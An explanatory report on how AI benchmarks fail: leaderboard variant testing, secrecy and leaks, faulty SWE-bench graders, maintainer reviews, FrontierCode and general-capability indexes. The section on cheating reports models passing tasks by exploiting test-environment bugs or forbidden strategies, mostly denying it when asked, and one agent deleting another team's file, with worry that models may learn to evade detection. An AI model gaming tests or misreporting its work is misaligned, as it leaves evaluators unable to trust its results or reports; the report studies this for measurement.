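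The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a lucky variant from choosing a better one. If the variants differ in quality, the best one may deserve its high rating, and the operators say that helping companies find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. New votes after the release gradually remove the advantage of luck, but a better variant keeps its lead.

However, a variant that voters prefer is not necessarily more capable. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that first appeared on the leaderboard differed from the downloadable one. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version.

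Willison found the operators' first reply to the study disappointing. They had said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, but a company can look at all the scores before choosing which model to release. He added that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company was doing.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, had published rules allowing companies to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately, so Arena was right that the policy was public. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues reported that no academic laboratory tested a private model during the period they studied. Arena said the option was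 open to everyone and that larger companies used it more because they developed more models. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, as Arena ran the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

Arena has since tightened its rules. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* required a "provisional" label on a released model until it had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release. This removes most of the effect of lucky scores. Companies can still test several variants and withhold the results, although Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number tested at once, for example to three, and publishing every score.

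### What four private benchmarks can show

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones. They concluded that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak, because only four of the benchmarks were private.

About half of the benchmarks in the study were highly saturated. If hiding the items cut this share to a quarter, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time, and hiding the items would then appear to have no effect. The four private benchmarks also differed from the public ones in other ways, such as their subjects and how carefully they were written, so even a clear difference in saturation would have been hard to attribute to secrecy.

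Saturation also differs from score inflation. Even a secure test saturates once the leading models can solve its items, and their high scores are then accurate. Bad contamination can make a test look unsaturated. For example, if two models have a true accuracy of 50% but one has seen some of the answers, they might score 70% and 50%. The gap would keep the saturation index low, but it would come entirely from one model's exposure to the answers.

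A more direct test would randomly divide one pool of items into a public half and a hidden half. If newer models did increasingly better on the public half than on the hidden half, publication would be inflating their scores. If both scores rose together, the models would be improving at this type of task, though perhaps with the help of practice on similar items.

### Private games unlike the public ones

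Randomly dividing test items into public and hidden sets protects against memorised answers, but developers can still practise on similar items because the public set shows them what the hidden one is like. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation concluded from its earlier benchmarks that hidden items must differ in kind from anything public to test generalisation.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones for the competition. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for each private one, because the public puzzles were also training material. ARC-AGI-3's public games serve only as a demonstration. The private games have a wider range of rules and overlap little with the public ones.

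To check that two games were different enough, the foundation considered how long a single program that solved both would have to be. If it could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. This test demands more than changing the colours or layout. All the games still share a screen format, a small set of actions and a structure of increasingly difficult levels, so developers can prepare for these features even if they cannot predict the rules.

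Some evidence suggests that the public games are a poor guide to the hidden ones. According to Faisal, one of the three winners of an interim prize in the 2026 competition reported that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. This is one developer's experience, but the foundation intended the public games to be a poor predictor, so a contestant cannot simply keep whatever works on those 25 games.

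However, the design makes leaks harder to detect. The ARC Prize Foundation monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores, and says a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private items have leaked. This works if the public items are easier, as in ARC-AGI-1, because a leak would raise the lower, semi-private score. According to the foundation's policy, the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 are easier than the public ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead. As a model approaches 100% on both sets, the gap narrows even if nothing has leaked.

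The two ARC-AGI-2 sets are so similar in difficulty that the foundation expects a system's scores on them to differ by no more than 3 points. But with 120 hidden puzzles, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points. A gap somewhat above 3 points could easily be due to chance, so a small leak would be hard to notice.

### Tests that keep changing

Benchmark makers can also publish their items and replace them regularly. LiveBench does this with questions from several fields, and LiveCodeBench with programming problems. If an item first appears after a model's training has ended, the model cannot have memorised it. Testers can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training ended. A sudden drop on the newer items would suggest contamination, provided they are not harder.

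Refreshing a test set protects it only temporarily, since published items can enter the next model's training data. If each new batch contains the same types of problem, a developer can also tune a model on the old batches to do well on the next.

Leading models sometimes score similarly even on benchmarks whose questions are refreshed. Akhtar and colleagues gave LiveCodeBench a saturation index of 0.77, which counts as high, and its first and fifth models were 3.9 points apart. LiveBench's index was 0.99, though its top scores were far from 100%. Models with similar abilities can score similarly on entirely new questions, so these figures do not show that refreshing the questions failed to prevent contamination.

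Chatbot Arena's prompts change continuously, but some repeat from month to month. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and about 9% had a close match. Companies with a lot of recent data from the site could therefore anticipate part of the next month's test. The researchers estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%.

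A changing test also makes it harder to compare models from different times. If one model scores 70% on the spring questions and another scores 74% on the autumn ones, the autumn questions may have been easier. The tester can run the older model on the autumn questions, but only if its maker still offers it. The tester can also keep some old questions in each new batch as a common reference, but newer models may have seen them.

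Arena combines votes from different periods, so changes in what users ask can distort its ratings. The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left the site in 2023 would have a rating based mostly on other languages. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two types of task. When one model left before the mix of tasks changed, all four ranked differently than if it had stayed.

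### Who keeps the items

A hidden test has to be run without revealing either the model or the test items. The simplest way is for the model's developer to hold the items and run the test, but then outsiders have to trust the developer's account of how it used the items. A third party can instead keep the items and send them to the model through the developer's servers, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its semi-private games. The foundation requires developers to agree not to retain the data. It also turns off web search, because a model's search queries could reveal the items.

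Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps such an agreement, and the risk grows with the number of tests. The foundation's twelve runs with GPT-6 Astra all went through OpenAI's service, and the records would be valuable training material because they include many successful games. The foundation acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time and plans to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year.

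Sending the model to the tester, as in the offline ARC Prize competition, avoids this exposure, but it only works if the model's owner is willing to hand over the weights. Testers therefore use the less secure semi-private test for the strongest commercial models.

Hidden items are also expensive to make. The foundation set up its own game studio for ARC-AGI-3. With ten testers per game, the 135 games required 1,350 first attempts, not counting games it rejected or revised. If the hidden games leak, the foundation will have to redo much of this work.

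Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers found wrong answers in MMLU because they could read the questions. They could not read the hidden problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and many errors remained until its maker, Epoch AI, reviewed the problems in 2026. Until then, readers could not tell how many of a model's failures were due to errors in the test. A benchmark maker can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing the items once it retires them.

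The organisation that holds the test items may also depend on the companies it tests. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts money and computing credits from AI companies. It names all its donors and says they get no special access to hidden items and no influence over the tests. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. An independent academic panel reviews the general policy but not every result, so these safeguards depend largely on the foundation's own conduct.

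### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows why such rules matter. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and received most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, far above earlier results. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

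A company that has a benchmark's problems and solutions can gain an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. It can test as many variants of its model as it likes, see which problems each one fails and release the best. It can also choose training material that covers the same areas of mathematics. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either with FrontierMath, but outsiders could not have detected it from the published scores.

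This access is unlikely to explain much of the latest models' scores. OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 non-public problems in Tier 4. After the corrections, 41 of the 48 remained, so OpenAI did not have at least 13 of them, unless it has received more since. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not seen.

The access mattered more for earlier results, when the best models solved only a handful of problems and two or three extra successes could change the ranking. Epoch AI could check for an advantage by reporting OpenAI's scores separately for the problems the company had and those it did not. On Tier 4 alone, with 28 problems in one group, 20 in the other and scores near 50%, the gap would have to be about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant. Including the easier tiers would make the comparison more precise, and running a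 rival's model on the same two groups would show whether one group was harder.

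## Whether a passed test means the task was done

A benchmark can grade answers wrongly even if its test items are kept secret. Most coding benchmarks grade code with automated tests. Code that passes them can still contain a bug or be too badly written for any project to accept, and a correct fix can fail them.

### Two kinds of grading error

A grader makes a false positive when it accepts bad work and a false negative when it rejects good work. Suppose a model does a share p of the tasks properly, and the grader accepts a share a of its bad solutions and rejects a share r of its good ones. The model's score is then

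score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model completes 50% of its tasks, and the tests accept 20% of failed attempts and reject 10% of successful ones. Its score is 45% + 10%, or 55%. If the tests rejected 20% of successful attempts instead, the score would be 50%, which is the correct figure even though one grade in five is wrong.

If a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, a very weak model scores close to a and a nearly perfect one scores close to 1 − r. Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling in the same way. The errors also shrink the measured gap between models. When a is 20% and r is 10%, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7. This holds only if both models have the same error rates, but a model that exploits the grader raises its own a.

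### Correct repairs that fail

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, which grades bug repairs with hidden tests, to have few such errors. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in 2024 to a best of 74.9% by August 2025, but the best score rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

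The auditors examined the 138 items (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The auditors found that 59.4% of the 138 items had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One item's task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The original fix for one SymPy item dealt with three bugs. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three. The remaining faulty items, 5.1% of those audited,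 had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited items and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 items, or 16.4%. On the other 362, o3's repairs regularly passed the tests, so those tests do not reject every correct solution, but the audit did not examine whether they also accept bad ones. If all 82 faulty items were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

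Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. It based this estimate partly on the fact that the items came from changes the projects had accepted. But a project's approval of the human fix is no evidence that the tests will accept a different correct fix. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Repairs the models had seen

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. On a 500-item benchmark, 31 items equal 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

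To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the human fix, so a judge model checked whether its prompts had revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some items, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the item's identifier.

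These results show that all three models had seen some of the items in training. OpenAI published examples but no count of the items seen, so it is unclear how much this exposure raised any model's score. The company concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement at software development. It stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public items of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 items as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and found 200 broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each item, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

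About 30% of the benchmark's items are broken, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed many of them. Some have tests so incomplete that a partial repair passes. This fault was the human reviewers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's items, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. On other broken items, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

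In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked items, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would need care for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited only items that o3 had trouble with. Removing the 82 faulty ones would therefore mostly raise scores and leave any overly lenient tests in place.

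### Would the project accept the repair?

METR (2026) asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review repairs that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 repairs. The repairs covered 95 items and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests.

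METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers which fixes were written by humans and which by models. The projects had merged all 47 into their code years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model that matched the human fixes would score 100%.

The models' average test score was 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of items and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed.

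Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty about its size because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human fixes, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, though some of this difference may reflect the strictness of pytest's only reviewer.

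Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional repairs for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. This is some evidence that the models were getting better at programming as well as at the benchmark, although a model that reproduces the human fix from its training data would also be more likely to satisfy a maintainer.

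The choice of grader also greatly affects a model's time horizon, METR's estimate of the length of task it can complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviews also differed from normal ones. The maintainers judged old bugs without their usual automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

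METR checked repairs that had failed the tests on 27 items and found only one that a maintainer would have merged. This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the 27 items were not a random sample, and the two studies counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct repair, but a model may still submit a wrong repair to such an item, or a working one that a maintainer would refuse because of its style.

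### Grading to the maintainers' standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode to test whether a project would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version. Maintainers chose tasks from their own projects and wrote the criteria for a solution. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

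Programs check some of the criteria, for instance by running the tests the model wrote on the unrepaired code, where a useful test should fail. A language model judges others, such as readability. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails a blocker. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. This code would pass most tests of behaviour, and programmers could reasonably disagree about whether it deserves a zero.

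Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on requirements a model should work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug where it occurs elsewhere in the code. At launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The scores of the eight models Cognition compared were spread over 28 points, up from 11 on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

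At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions meet all the blockers, and the true share is probably higher because a solution that meets them can still lose points for style. The score therefore doesn't show that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the solutions. The tasks are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between this score and the 80% range on that benchmark doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading alone.

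Most of the evidence that FrontierCode's grades are accurate comes from Cognition. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but they describe it in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition could test the grades by having maintainers review a sample of new solutions without seeing the scores, as METR did.

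### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can also cause false positives by cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. A tester who finds cheating has to decide how to count those runs.

Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. B passes 60 honestly and fails 40.

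| Treatment of cheated runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 70% | 60% |
| Count as failures | 50% | 60% |
| Leave out | 62.5% (50 of 80) | 60% |

With each choice, the tester assumes something about how A would have done on those 20 tasks without cheating. A tester who counts the runs as passes assumes A would have solved them all, and one who counts them as failures assumes it would have solved none. A tester who leaves them out assumes A would have done as well as on the other 80, which is too generous if A cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. The scores also depend on how much cheating the tester detects. If the tester catches only half of it and counts those runs as failures, both models score 60%.

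METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by more than a factor of 20 depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. When it counted the cheated runs as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

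METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Cheating has also distorted scores on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and inspected the record of every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it falls to 26.1% if cheated passes count as failures, or to about 31% if they are excluded. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that most of the five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute did not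 admit cheating when asked.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant of a scenario run five times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

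| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences suggest that cheating can distort comparisons between models as well as raise their scores. The small differences mean little, because it would take about 8,000 independent runs per model to show that 0.8% and 1.1% really differ.

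Nobody can use these rates to correct scores on another benchmark, because how often models cheat depends on the tasks and instructions. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes harmful shortcuts that have little to do with a grader, as in one run where an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. A low rate also includes only the cheating that testers detected. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

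### The cost and consistency of human grading

Human reviewers can catch many of these errors, but they are slow and expensive. The maintainers who built the first version of FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, which adds up to about three years of full-time work for one person. Automated tests cost little to rerun, and FrontierCode's criteria can be reused for later models, but a study like METR's needs new human reviews for every model.

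Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The maintainers who reviewed fixes for METR rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. Each item in SWE-bench Verified had three expert reviews, but a later review found serious faults in 82 items. On SWE-bench Pro, the human reviewers found 49 more broken items than the AI agents and the researcher did.

Inconsistent grading distorts a benchmark score less than a consistent mistake does. If reviewers are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, many of their errors cancel out over a large number of items, whereas a test that requires the name get_annotation always rejects a correct repair that uses another name. But some disagreement between reviewers isn't random. Maintainers may have raised their standards since they accepted the old fixes, and METR notes that standards may also shift as AI agents write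 and review more code. METR divided the scikit-learn repairs between two maintainers. Having both review the same repairs would have shown how often they disagree.

Testers can reduce the amount of human review by grading everything automatically and having people check a random sample. Suppose a model passes 70% of a large benchmark. Reviewers read 100 of its passes and 100 of its failures, and judge 20 of the passes to be bad work and 10 of the failures to be good. The estimated share of tasks done properly is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The tester would need a new sample for each model, because a model that writes careless code or cheats will have more bad work among its passes.

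## Measuring general capability across tasks

Even a well-protected benchmark with an accurate grader covers only one kind of task. Researchers judge general capability either by combining scores from many benchmarks or by testing how well a model performs on a task that nobody prepared it for. The two methods reflect different ideas of what general capability is and can rank the same systems differently.

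### Doing many things and learning new ones

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" contributed to all the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A model is generally capable in this sense if it scores high on the factor that many benchmarks have in common.

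In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skills that a system already has are weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce them with enough training data. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

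CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, shows how much the two meanings can differ. It starts each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while GPT-4o, which was trained on a vast amount of text, solved 9% of the public ones. But CompressARC cannot answer a question or write a program, so GPT-4o would beat it on almost any other benchmark and ranks far higher on the common factor. CompressARC is better at learning a new grid puzzle from a few examples, but it is not generally intelligent by Chollet's definition either, since that would require learning many kinds of skill.

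### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index expresses the common factor as a number. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is the logistic function of a(C − D), which traces an S-shaped curve:

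score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the items are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from very easy to very hard. With a slope of 1, the expected scores are:

| C − D | Expected score | Gain from the last unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
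| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

One unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top. On a 200-item benchmark, the first gain is 46 more correct answers and the second is about 2, which chance could easily hide. A saturated benchmark therefore provides little information about capability, and the index relies on harder benchmarks to place the best models.

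Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI publishes the index on a more convenient scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores have no meaning by themselves, and the index has no maximum.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

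The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, so the index compares them indirectly, through models in between whose benchmarks overlap.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 0. Model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. Y scores 12% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 4. If model Z scores 50% on the new benchmark, its capability is also 4. Z is therefore four units above X on the index, although the two models have no benchmark in common.

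This calculation works with a single linking model because the slopes are known. In practice, the slope of a new benchmark is also unknown, and estimating it requires scores from at least two models of different known capability. These scores should not be too close to 0% or 100%. At a slope of 1, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, more than a year of progress at the frontier.

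The index also needs a fixed scale, because the predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were increased by the same number, or if they were all doubled and every slope halved. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores, and systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many harnesses for SWE-bench Verified.

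The fitted curves predict most scores reasonably well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the curves overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the items stay the same. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (September 2026) reported that Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra clearly first, with 169 points. A rival index from Artificial Analysis gave it 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Both indexes are meant to summarise general ability, but they combine different tests.

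### How much one factor explains

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. Researchers can check this with factor analysis or the related principal component analysis, using either to look for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences in scores. If one factor accounted for all the variation, a model's value on that factor would determine its score on every benchmark. With ten unrelated benchmarks and enough models, the largest factor would account for little more than a tenth of the variation.

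Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie models' scores across tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and related them to reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor. The disagreement is partly due to method, because Burnell and colleagues used a technique that divides the variance among several correlated factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes it partly to the choice of tests, which would have to cover most relevant abilities to reveal how those abilities are related.

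Two more studies found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten popular benchmarks and concluded that many measure the same thing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Because more than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing, they measured the variance using smaller groups of models that had all been tested on the same benchmarks.

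| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78.2% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 | 13 | 89.6% |

In tests of people, the largest factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer. The larger share for AI models does not mean that they are more general than people, because the models in these studies come from different years. Suppose one old model scores 20% in mathematics and 30% in coding, and another scores 30% in mathematics and 20% in coding. One new model scores 70% in mathematics and 80% in coding, and another scores 80% in mathematics and 70% in coding. Within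 each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models the correlation is +0.92, because the new models are better at both.

The median rank correlation between Epoch AI's benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as within a field (0.79). Epoch AI likewise warns that some of these benchmarks include models released years apart, which would rank similarly on almost any test.

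Krakauer tried to avoid this problem by analysing shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the largest factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He sees signs of growing specialisation, but the later group has only four models. With so few, the largest factor would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated random numbers. The figures for the later group therefore cannot show whether the general factor weakened.

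### The dimension that separates Claude from GPT

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a general factor doesn't explain. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, with missing scores estimated from similar cases. The largest component explains about half the variance. All its weights are positive, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks.

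The next component is much smaller and only borderline significant compared with random data. Models with high values on it tend to do well on tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and poorly on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

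Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their index's prediction errors. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. Several Gemini models did the opposite. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had optimised for different things.

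Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component, but a slightly different one. It has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Older Claude models rank high on it, but so does Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Because the component changes with the dataset, it is not firmly established as a trait of Claude models. Both analyses still show that two models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model can score 155 points overall and 160 in mathematics.

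### Why a common factor is not proof of transfer

A general factor shows that models good at one task tend to be good at others, but not that improving a model at one task makes it better at the rest. Suppose 40 benchmarks test 40 unrelated skills, and a company buys separate training data for each. If its next model scores 10 points higher on all 40, the index will rise as much as if a single underlying ability had improved.

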